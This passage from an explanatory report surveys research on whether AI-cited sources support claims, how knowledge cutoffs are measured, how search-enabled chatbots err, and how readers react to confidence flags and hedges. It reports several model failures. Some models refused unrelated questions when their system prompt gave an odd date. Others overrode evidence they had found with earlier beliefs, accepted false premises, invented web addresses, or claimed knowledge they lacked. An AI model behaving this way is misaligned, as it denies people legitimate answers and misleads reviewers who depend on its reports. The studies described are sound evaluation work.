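These were the best and the worst of the 11 commercial models, plus three in between. A reviewer who opens a link and sees a page on the right subject therefore still knows very little about whether the page supports the claim. In a report with 40 cited claims, the cited pages would fail to support about nine claims if Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the report and about 24 if GPT-5 Mini did. Newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra may do better or worse.

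The method may understate the rates. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the model had written from memory. When the judge was uncertain about a claim, it counted the claim as unsupported. Onweller and colleagues adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but a language model still made the final judgements.

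More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. A long list of sources is therefore no reason to check a report less carefully.

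Other audits give very different rates. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2025) examined AI search engines and deep research agents and found that many statements had no support in the sources the systems listed. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) studied the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Petrova's *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* (2026) reports that about one claim in nine had no support in the cited sources, although those sources were often highly credible. The AI Downside's blog post *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don't Check Out* (2026) describes a check by Haus Research of 1,826 citations in Perplexity's answers about technology companies.

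| Systems | What the audit measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11 commercial models writing research reports, 2026 | Cited page supports the claim | 39–77% |
| AI search engines and research agents, 2025 | Citation accuracy | 40–80% |
| Google AI Overviews, 2026 | Claim has support in the cited sources | about 89% |
| Perplexity, 2026 | Page opens and contains at least one of the cited figures | 65% |

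The percentages aren't directly comparable. If a sentence has three citations and only one supports it, Onweller and colleagues would count one success and two failures, while an audit that asks whether any cited source supports the claim would count one success. The questions also differ in difficulty, since a search summary may need one fact from one page and a research report may combine dozens. In the Perplexity audit, questions about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, 44.3%, so a council official would have good reason to open the citation for a commissioner's name.

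A link can also lead to a page that never existed. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3 to 13% of cited web addresses were invented. According to the paper, an earlier benchmark found citation accuracy between 78% for OpenAI Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, but such benchmarks don't check whether the addresses exist. If 10% of citations have invented addresses and an audit finds support for 80% of the ones it can open, only 72% of all the citations support their claims. A program can easily catch many dead links, so a reviewer shouldn't have to spend time on them.

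### Gemini's double-check button

Ordinary users of Google's Gemini chatbot could once press "Double-check response" below an answer to have Gemini look for similar statements with Google Search. Microsoft's *Make clear how well the system can do what it can do*, a collection of design examples, describes how the feature showed users when it was searching and when it was evaluating the statements, and then coloured them.

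According to Google's older help page, green meant that the search had found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant that it had found content likely to be different, or nothing relevant. A statement had no highlight if Gemini didn't have enough information to evaluate it, or if the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

Orange therefore covered two situations that a reviewer has to handle differently. A page that gives the tram fare as 3 crowns is evidence against the model's figure, but a search that finds no page about the fare leaves the reviewer with no evidence either way. Unhighlighted text was also ambiguous, since it could be an unchecked fact or an opinion. The feature also skipped some content, including certain tables, where many reports put their numbers.

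According to the page, the link beside a green statement wasn't necessarily the source Gemini had used to write it. So the feature found support after the fact and didn't show where the statement came from. On its safety page, Google nevertheless called the feature "Built-in fact checking", which overstates what a search for similar statements can do.

Google's newer help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes a Sources button that opens a panel of links to websites, the user's files or connected emails and documents. It no longer mentions double-checking or the colours. Not every answer has the button, and the links may lead only to content related to parts of the answer. A reviewer who follows the current instructions has to compare each claim with its source by hand.

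Arena (2026), a site where people compare AI models, has an experimental Fact Checker that asks several models about each claim, highlights where they agree or disagree, and gives a percentage for how likely the claim is to be accurate. Its flags look similar to markers for unsourced statements, but they are "I doubt this" flags, because none of the models has to produce a document. They also miss any error that all the models have learned.

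### Wikipedia's "citation needed"

Wikipedia has marked missing sources for much longer than any chatbot has. Editors who find a statement without a source can add the tag "citation needed" directly after it. The tag is a request for a source and doesn't mean the statement is false. Wikipedia's rules require sources for anything readers are likely to challenge, so editors don't have to tag uncontroversial statements.

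Adding a tag takes a few seconds, but finding a good source can take an hour, so a backlog builds up. Kuznetsov, Novotny and colleagues (2022), in *Templates and Trust-o-meters*, found that more than 480,000 pages carried at least one of nine common warning banners in August 2020. This figure only roughly indicates the backlog of missing sources, because the banners also cover problems such as advertising, and the count leaves out the small tags inside the text.

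The tags also don't show how many sources are missing. Baigutanova, Myung and colleagues (2023), in *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, used a program that scores each sentence from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to need a citation. They counted the sentences that scored above 0.5 and calculated:

reference need = sentences that need a citation but have none ÷ all sentences that need one

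If three sentences in an article need a citation and two have one, the article's reference need is 1/3. The measure fell by 20 percentage points over a decade, and more than half of the sentences that need a citation now have one, but many still don't, despite the work of a large community of volunteers. A council that asks a model to tag every unsourced claim will probably collect tags faster than its staff can deal with them, unless it limits the tags to claims that matter, such as figures, quotations and names.

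Kuznetsov and colleagues tested how warnings affect readers' trust. They recruited 1,491 people online and showed each one of four Wikipedia articles, with a single notice at the top or none. The survey asked about the notice, and 48.5% of readers had completely missed it. The results below cover only people who noticed it and rated the article's trustworthiness on a seven-point scale.

| Notice | Change in trust | p |
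|---|---|---|
| Article needs additional citations | −0.66 | 0.43 |
| Article has too few citations in the text | −0.39 | 0.95 |
| References have general problems | −1.44 | 0.002 |
| Editors dispute some references | −1.60 | below 0.001 |

Readers lost trust when editors disputed the sources, but the banners about missing citations had no significant effect on trust. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest that casual readers may not understand Wikipedia's terms. Readers may also have reasoned correctly that a missing citation is weaker evidence about an article's reliability than a disputed one. With only 20 to 25 people in each group, a moderate loss of trust from the citation banners could have gone undetected.

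A second experiment, with 140 people, tested where to put a notice. About 55% noticed it when it was above the article, and making it twice as tall didn't help. In the top right corner, 33% noticed a still notice and 56% noticed a slowly blinking one. None of this tested the "citation needed" tag itself. More people might notice the tag than a banner because it appears in the text they are reading, but this is a guess.

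Reassuring notices, such as one that editors disputed none of the references, didn't raise trust significantly either. In a third experiment, 383 people saw an article with or without a coloured gauge that combined several measures of quality. The gauge's two highest levels raised trust in the article by about one point on average, and trust dropped sharply once the gauge reached yellow. The researchers set the gauge's level themselves, so the result shows that such a signal can raise or lower trust whether or not it is accurate.

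### Sources that are wrong and unsourced claims that are true

A matching program can only be as reliable as the documents it searches. If Marrowby's website still has last year's staff page, a program will find Verrin's name there and mark the claim as sourced, even though it is false. A program that stops at the first match will also accept 14 kilometres as the length of the tram line and never reach the table that gives 12.4.

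In the study by Xu and colleagues, one participant also complained of outdated sources, and another called answers about hydrogen misleading and incorrect. The underlines couldn't show either problem, because the program compared quotations only with the collection. It would also have flagged a true quotation if the collection didn't include its source.

On the open web, people can create sources for AI systems to cite. The AI Downside reports that Trellner Research found 215,128 machine-made pages about the "best software" on three linked websites. This network had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. A citation to one of these pages could pass every test in the audits, since the link works, the page is relevant and it contains the same claim as the answer.

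The tram line did open in 1998, although the model gave no source for the date. If the official deleted every claim marked "[no source]", the briefing would lose this correct date along with the mayor's invented quotation. Using both kinds of flag helps the official tell them apart, because the model marked only the quotation as uncertain.

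## Dating tests: what models know about their own cutoff

A program can confirm that a page names Tomas Verrin as Marrowby's transport commissioner, but not that he still holds the post. The reviewer also needs to know how old the information is, which depends on four dates.

### Four dates

| Date | In the Marrowby example | How the model can learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated cutoff, when the training data end according to the developer | January 2026 | From later training or hidden instructions |
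| Effective cutoff, up to which its knowledge of a subject is current | June 2025 for city officials | It can't look this up; someone has to measure it |
| Release date, when the developer publishes the model | May 2026 | From hidden instructions, the user or a search |
| Today's date | December 2026 | From hidden instructions, the user or a search |

Training data mix text from many years, and nothing in them marks where they end. Developers therefore often put dates in the system prompt, which the user doesn't see. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) describes how this works in open models. Each model comes with a chat template, a piece of code that turns a conversation into the model's input. Many recent templates, including some from Meta, Mistral, IBM and OpenAI, take today's date from the computer's clock and insert it before the user's message. The Llama 3.2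 template also has a fixed line with the model's stated cutoff. The Mistral and IBM Granite templates add the date only if the application supplies no system prompt, so an organisation that writes its own may unknowingly remove the date.

A developer may also state more than one cutoff. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave February 2025 as the cutoff for Claude Haiku 4.5's general and reliable knowledge, and July 2025 as the end of its full training data. A note that gives only the later date would be accurate about the data but would make the model's reliable knowledge look five months more recent than it is.

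A model's release date sets an upper limit on its training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that most developers don't change a model's weights after release, so the model can't know about later events unless the system prompt mentions them.

### Measuring the effective cutoff

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, and a way to measure it, in *Dated Data*. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of Wikipedia's most edited articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well open models predicted the opening of each version. They used perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A mean of 0.6 gives a perplexity of 1.67, and a mean of 0.3 gives 3.33, so lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model. If a model's perplexity is lowest on the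 versions from March 2020, its knowledge of Wikipedia's subjects probably dates from about then.

Three families of models trained on the Pile collection best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that collection. RedPajama's training data included a copy from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from mid-2019, almost four years older.

Cheng and colleagues found two reasons in the training data:

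- New web crawls contain old text. A crawl from 2023 can pick up copies of Wikipedia articles as they stood in 2016. More than 80% of the Wikipedia articles in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.
- Filters that should remove duplicates miss near-copies. One collection had two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. Old versions have had more time to spread, so extra copies pull the model's knowledge back in time.

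Models trained on the Pile show a sharp match with Wikipedia as it stood in March 2020, partly because the dataset includes its Wikipedia copy three times. When Cheng and colleagues tested a model trained without the repeats, the sharp match disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. A developer can therefore make a model's knowledge more current by repeating the newest documents in its training data.

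Perplexity measures how familiar a text is to a model, not what the model would answer. A model could have read the old version of a page more often and still give the new commissioner's name when asked. The researchers were also able to confirm their explanation only for models with public training data. One of them says in Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) that they applied the same methods to closed models but couldn't verify the results.

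### Asking about dated events

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models about the news. From about 8,400 candidates, they chose 1,713 questions by hand, roughly seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. The answers had to be hard to guess before the event, such as the date the actor Adan Canto died. Another model compared each response with the correct answer and scored it from 0 to 2.

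A program then looked for dates at which the average score changed abruptly. Suppose a model's scores for six weeks are 1.7, 1.6, 1.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. A single average gives a total squared error of 3.39. Separate averages for the first three weeks and the last three reduce it to 0.01. The program adds a penalty to the error for each break, so that it doesn't split the series at every small fluctuation. With a penalty of 1, the first break lowers the total from 3.39 to 1.01, but a second would raise it.

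| Model | Cutoff stated by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Breaks found in the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March and June 2024 |

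GPT-OSS-120B gave a date for its own cutoff that was two years too early, while the date its developer gave was ten months too late. If a model's date is too early, it will flag many claims as possibly outdated even though its information about them is current. A date that is too late does more harm, because claims about the months between the real cutoff and the stated one carry no warning.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such partial cutoffs reflect separate phases of training. However, 14 of the 35 models they list, from nine developers, have a break in February 2023. A change in the questions, or in the news pages available to all the developers' crawlers, would explain this better than nine similar training schedules.

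The prompt told models to write "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions after its last break, but GPT-OSS-120B declined only 32% after its own, even though it had probably never read about the events. Refusals make the measurement less certain, because a model may have learned to decline questions about a period that its training data cover.

### Newer models

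Li and colleagues repeated the exercise in November 2026 with 9,000 multiple-choice questions about finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. To each model's monthly accuracy, they fitted a line that is flat at a high level, falls at a constant rate, then is flat at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the boundary.

| Model | Release | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
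|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

These stated dates are much closer to the measured ones than RedPajama's was, and the two OpenAI models seem to have some knowledge from after their stated cutoffs. But a single cutoff month doesn't show how gradually knowledge declines. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before the boundary. Its boundary also varied by subject, from March 2026 for market movements to August 2026 for economic policy.

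A model can lack facts from before its cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 37% of the four-option questions for January 2025 correctly, while random guessing would give 25%. If it picked at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it had learned only about 16% of the answers.

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that errors on forecasting questions jumped at each model's own cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Human forecasters found questions from before and after the cutoffs about equally hard, so harder questions alone don't explain the jumps.

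### Claims to know and actual knowledge

A cutoff note would be more useful if the model could identify which facts from a given period it had learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as inflation rates and share prices. The models chose a value in one prompt, and in another they also chose between "I know this value" and "I do not know this value".

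GPT-5 marked 38% of the facts as known. Among those it marked as unknown, it picked the right value 61% of the time, when chance was about 27%. For example, it marked Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 as unknown, then guessed 55.51, which was correct to the cent. Its labels were still somewhat informative, since it was right on 95% of the facts it marked as known.

Llama-3.3-70B's error was more dangerous. Its accuracy on economic figures fell to chance after mid-2021, but its answers still claimed knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters later. Its scores on news questions first dropped in February 2023, so a model's knowledge of economic figures can end about a year and a half before its knowledge of the news starts to fade. A reviewer who knew only the model's stated cutoff, December 2023, would trust its figures from 2022 even though they were no more accurate than chance.

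### Telling a model the year

If the system prompt gives today's date, a model should be able to work out how old its knowledge is. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) tested how far the date affects what a model writes, using two kinds of test:

- The direct test asks for the year, for instance by requesting a story about the current year that begins with that year.
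- The verb-tense test gives the model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measures the probability of "was" and "were" against "is", "are" and "will". The first year for which the present and future forms are more likely counts as the model's current year.

They then tested OLMo2-1B, a small open model, with prompts that gave each year from 1900 to 2250 as the current year. A version trained with a year in its system prompt gave the right year in the direct test 94.6% of the time. In the verb-tense test, it matched the target only 1.7% of the time, or for about six of the 351 years. Whatever year the prompt gave, the verbs still implied a year between 2019 and 2030.

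The two results differ because a model learns to match verb tenses to years before it learns to state the current year. In pretraining, it reads huge numbers of sentences that pair past years with past-tense verbs, and it stores this link in its weights much as it stores a fact. Across 13 models that had only been through pretraining, the verb-tense year differed from the end of the training data by about ten months on average, compared with 2.7 years for an estimate based on perplexity. A model learns to state the current year when its developer trains it to follow instructions, which also teaches it to repeat a year from the prompt. When van Adrichem and colleagues retrained OLMo2-1B on instructions with every year moved forward by 200, it stated that the year was 2223, while its verbs still implied 2022.

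Larger models did somewhat better. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and matched it in the verb-tense test 53% of the time, compared with 1% for Qwen3.5-9B. The study tested verbs rather than facts, and most of the target years were decades away, whereas a council only needs the model to allow for a year or two. Even so, the results are a good reason not to treat a correct date at the top of a briefing as evidence that the model accounted for that date in the rest.

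In experiments with facts, too, a date in the prompt changes how a model describes its knowledge much more than it changes the knowledge it uses. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 to answer as of a past date, the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy hardly changed (76% and 75%). *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that older models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic often used later knowledge even when the prompt forbade it.

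### One note for the text or a marker for each claim

The simplest flag for old information is one sentence for the whole text, such as "My training data end in January 2026, so some details may be out of date." It is easy to add and almost never wrong, but it applies equally to facts that won't change, such as the year a tram line opened, and facts that might, such as who the commissioner is.

Marking each claim that can change is more useful, as in "Tomas Verrin [office-holder, from memory, may have changed]". The fare could be marked "[annual report, 2024]", so the reviewer can see how old the source is.

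A model that flags only names and prices as possibly out of date would miss outdated claims that don't look as if they could change. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood required action. The model answered from older American standards without warning that its information might be old, although the European Union had set a stricter limit in February 2024.

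Markers can also be ranked by how quickly a kind of fact goes out of date. If a share r of such facts changes each year, at a steady rate, then after t years:

chance that the claim is outdated = 1 − (1 − r)^t

If 15% of commissioners in cities like Marrowby change each year, a recalled name has a 1 − 0.85^0.5 = 8% chance of being outdated after six months and a 1 − 0.85² = 28% chance after two years. The last column below applies the earlier rule that a claim is worth checking once its chance of being wrong passes 5%. The yearly rates are only illustrations.

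| Claim | Change per year | Outdated after six months | Outdated after two years | Passes 5% after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening year | 0% | 0% | 0% | never |
| Length of the line | 1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5 years |
| Name of the commissioner | 15% | 8% | 28% | 4 months |
| Fare | 40% | 23% | 64% | 5 weeks |

Estimates of whether a model's answer is outdated should count time from the model's effective cutoff, not its stated one. In December 2026, a city official's name that was current in January 2026 has a 14% chance of being outdated. If the model's knowledge of city officials actually stopped in December 2024, the chance is 28%.

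The same calculation can correct a confidence score. The model rated Verrin's name at 95%, which is at best the chance that he held the post when the model's knowledge ended. Multiplying this by the chance that he is still there two years later gives 0.95 × 0.85² = 69%. His name would then be third on the list of claims to check, ahead of the line's length, rated 75%, instead of being left off.

Real turnover is uneven. If commissioners usually leave after an election, the chance that one has been replaced stays low for years and then jumps, so a reviewer who knows the election date should use it instead of the formula. The dating studies measured what models know and didn't test markers, so the case for marking each claim rests on this kind of arithmetic, not on an experiment.

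### Real events that a model calls false

Outdated knowledge can also make a model reject a true claim. Suppose the official replaces Verrin's name with that of his successor, Ida Korsel, and asks the model to check the briefing. The model's training data includes many pages that name Verrin and none that name Korsel in that post. If the model treats this data as current, it will report Korsel's name as an error and suggest changing it back.

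Pęzik and colleagues discuss a possible answer that shows the same mistake. Asked when the boxer George Foreman died, a model might reply that he "is still alive as of 2025", although he died in March of that year. The reply agrees with the training data but contradicts the question, which assumes he has died. They warn that an automatic grader might even accept it as correct.

A model can also refuse to answer because it misjudges the date. Zahran and colleagues searched for the dates in the system prompt that would disrupt models most. Some dates far from the stated cutoff, such as ones in 1941 and 1963, lowered two Llama models' accuracy by about 15 to 37 points on some tests, mostly because the models refused to answer questions unrelated to the date. Dates between 2024 and 2026 caused no significant loss, so the risk comes more from badly set clocks than from ordinary use.

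If a claim is about something after the model's cutoff, "I have no record of this" is a more accurate flag than "this is false". The official can ask for the first wording in the request. A reviewer should check the date of any event the model flags as false, and find a current page about it before changing the text.

### What search changes

A model with a search tool can read pages from after its cutoff. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. Each day, the researchers had a model write 25 questions from that day's articles for each of six regional BBC News services, 2,100 questions in all. Each question included the current date and five possible answers.

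Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, Grok 4 95.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 93.7%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o-mini 69.0%. With search turned off, accuracy on the English questions fell by 31 to 46 points, to between 51 and 61%. It stayed that high partly because the answer options helped the models guess. When the researchers removed the options on one day in April, average accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, which is closer to what a user asking a question would get.

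Search eliminates most errors caused by outdated memory but introduces errors caused by using the wrong page. Of the 1,497 wrong answers that Suzgun and colleagues classified, 39% came from failing to find relevant material and 33% from using a page on the same subject with different details. One Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant crews, but a chatbot found an English page that gave 10 to 12% and answered 10%. The researchers note in Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), that models gave little or no sign of such a substitution. All six chatbots did worst in Hindi, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89 to 91% for the other services.

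In another 8% of the errors, the model found evidence but overrode it with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21%. So a model could open the council's current staff page and still answer "Verrin".

A user may also put an outdated fact into the question, for example by asking which tram stop Commissioner Verrin opened last week. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about real events and adding the option "Insufficient information to answer".

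| Chatbot | Correct, ordinary questions | Correct, questions with a false detail | False details noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85% | 19% | 36% |

(The first column covers all six services, and the other two cover English questions from four days.)

Grok 4 gave the most correct answers, but Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet detected more of the false details. Detecting them can be more useful to a reviewer than a few extra correct answers, provided the reply points them out. GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false details without flagging them.

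These conditions are favourable in some ways, because search engines index the BBC well and a question about today's news makes it obvious that the model should search. The need to search isn't obvious when the request is for six sentences on a tram line, so the model may write the commissioner's name from memory even though it could have looked it up. But newer chatbots may do better than these six.

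The classification attributed only 2% of the errors to confused or outdated dates, but Suzgun and colleagues think this is too low, because many wrong pages were also wrong about the time. A link alone doesn't reveal that problem, but a marker such as "[council staff page, updated March 2025]" would show the official that the page is too old to establish who is commissioner in December 2026.

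## Experiments with readers: what people do with the flags

A marker such as "[council staff page, updated March 2025]" helps only if the official notices it, looks for a newer page and corrects the name. Experiments with readers measure different steps in this process. A flag can do well at one step and badly at another, so whether it "works" depends on which step the researchers measured.

### Four outcomes

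| Outcome | Usual measure | Example: the mayor's invented quotation |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | A rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | The official rates the model as reliable |
| Agreement with the model | Share of final answers that match the model's | The official leaves the quotation in |
| Checking | Links opened, searches, time spent | The official looks for the speech in an archive |
| Accuracy of the final decision | Share of final answers that are right | The briefing goes out without the quotation |

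High agreement is good only if the model is right. For yes-or-no questions, where anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, a simple formula links agreement and accuracy. With s for the share of the model's answers that are right:

accuracy = s × agreement with right answers + (1 − s) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

Suppose half the model's answers are right, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. If a flag raises both acceptance rates by 10 points, people accept more right answers but reject fewer wrong ones, and their accuracy is still 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 65%. The formula has no term for trust, and checking affects accuracy only if it helps people tell right answers from wrong ones.

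### Four displays for the same answers

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured all four outcomes in one experiment. The researchers gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Participants could open the links in the answer or search Google before they decided.

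The text of the answers was the same for everyone, but each group of 48 people saw a different display:

- The baseline group saw no confidence information.
- One group saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer, which the model had stated itself.
- One group saw a diagram of the reasoning. It linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, with a score for each.
- One group saw coloured words. The lower the model's token probability for a word, the darker its red background.

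| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 67% | 66% | 67% | 73% |
| Opened a link | 56% | no clear change | 32% | no clear change |
| Searched the web | 34% | no clear change | 25% | no clear change |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 4.16 |
| Right final answers | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

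Coloured words significantly raised agreement. The diagram significantly reduced link clicks and searches, and both the diagram and the bar lowered people's confidence in their own answers. No display significantly changed accuracy, the time people took or their trust in the system.

With coloured words, agreement with right answers rose from 83% to 89%, but agreement with wrong answers also rose, from 52% to 57%. The extra agreement didn't help because these two changes almost cancelled out in the formula.

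The fall in checking suggests that detailed flags may discourage people from verifying answers. Of the participants who said they hadn't verified the answers despite seeing confidence scores, 12 had seen the diagram, five the bar and four the coloured words. One person in the diagram group saw no need to check because the tool had summarised all the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people examined the diagram instead of outside sources, which is a poor substitute because the model produced both the answer and the scores.

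Less checking didn't lower accuracy here, but perhaps only because checking didn't help much. The questions were so hard that one participant who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got half of them wrong. Searching less could do more harm when a search can settle the question, such as who Marrowby's transport commissioner is.

Some of these results may be due to chance. The study compared each of three displays with the baseline on ten measures, and one or two of those 30 comparisons would probably look significant even if the displays had no effect. The paper also gives different click rates in a separate analysis, where link clicks with the diagram were 12% for right answers and 20% for wrong ones. The displays differed in how they calculated confidence and how they looked, as well as in level of detail. The study deliberately used the scores a current system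 might show, which are often too high, so more accurate scores might have helped people more.

### "I'm not sure, but"

An earlier experiment had a more hopeful result. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight medical questions of the same kind. Most of them also saw answers that the researchers had taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023 and presented as coming from an invented search engine. Half the answers were wrong. In two groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

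| Group | Agreement with the model | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

(The last group never saw the model's answers, so 58.4% is how often they reached the same answer on their own.)

First-person hedges raised readers' accuracy by almost 9 percentage points. General hedges produced a smaller gain that was not statistically significant. But people who saw no AI answers were at least as accurate as those who saw hedged ones, so the hedges mostly offset mistakes caused by the model's wrong answers. The people without AI answers were also faster, taking about 1.6 minutes per question instead of 2.1.

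The researchers added hedges to answers at random, so a hedge gave no information about whether an answer was right. The hedges probably worked by making people look more closely. In the first-person group, people said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When the model was wrong, they gave the right answer 52.0% of the time if it had hedged and 43.6% if it hadn't. When the model was right, a hedge lowered their accuracy only slightly, from 92.2% to 89.2%.

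Random hedges helped because the model was so often wrong. If people reacted the same way to a model that is right 90% of the time, random hedges would lower their accuracy on hedged answers by about 2 points. They would lose 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.7 points where the model was right and gain 0.1 × 8.4 = 0.8 points where it was wrong. With these reactions, random hedges help only if the model is right less than about 74% of the time. For a more accurate model, hedges have to fall mainly on wrong answers to help, which requires a way to identify the answers that are likely to be wrong.

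The study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on people's own accounts of what they checked. Participants said they had used the linked sources for 64 to 72% of the answers, but opened a link for only 31 to 35%. Some may have counted reading the list of links as using the sources. One wrote that they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title gave the same answer.

### What people take 85% to mean

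A percentage looks more precise than "I'm not sure", but people disagree about what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 who used chatbots at least weekly, and showed them mock-ups of confidence scores. The interviewees understood a score in at least four ways:

- as the chance that the answer is right
- as the share of the answer that is accurate
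- as the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- as a sign that the AI has already checked its answer.

Several people changed their interpretation of the 85% confidence figure during the interview, and each interpretation calls for a different amount of checking. If an answer contains 20 claims, a reader who thinks 85% of them are accurate should expect three errors, while one who thinks the whole answer has an 85% chance of being right should expect to find none most of the time. Someone who thinks the AI has already checked the answer may not check it at all, and one interviewee said that high confidence would mean there was no need to verify. Eight interviews with young people are too few to show how common each interpretation is, but a tool can avoid the problem by replacing "85%" with "about 3 of these 20 claims are likely to be wrong".

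Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. About 95% said they sometimes verified answers, about 4% said they never did, and about 1% said they always did. Looking for more information online was one of the most common methods, and asking the chatbot how confident it was was among the least common. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure of an answer about health, and 59% thought so for everyday questions such as recipes.

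In the last part of the study, 5,151 people each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's right or wrong answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, calculated the acceleration of a block or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug. It came with either no indicator or one of five kinds: a "high" or "low" confidence label, the same label in a speech bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with confident or cautious wording. People rated the answer and the chatbot, then learned whether the answer was right and rated the chatbot again.

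At first, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point scale, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63. The confidence indicators shifted ratings by the same amount, from 3.62 for low confidence to 3.77 for high, although the researchers had assigned both levels to right and wrong answers alike. The type of indicator made little difference. People trusted plain labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, but ratings often didn't differ from those of people who saw no indicator.

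Once people knew whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between the types of indicator disappeared. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. This suggests that a good display won't protect a chatbot's reputation for long if its answers are wrong. Flags can still affect a review, because a reviewer has to decide before learning whether the answer is right, and at that stage the indicators did influence people a little.

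Trust also fell further after a high-confidence indicator than after a low one. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious scores may therefore be safer. But scores that are too low give a reviewer more true claims to check.

The experiment measured opinions about a single screenshot. Participants didn't have to act on the answer and couldn't click on a source, so the experiment can't show whether an indicator would have changed what they checked or decided.

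### Colouring every phrase

If people read confidence scores in different ways, colours might be easier to use. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested colour schemes in two experiments, each with 104 IBM employees. Participants saw a question, an answer with many errors and a source text they could treat as true. In the first experiment, the question was about Beyoncé's films, and the researchers wrote an answer that was about half wrong.

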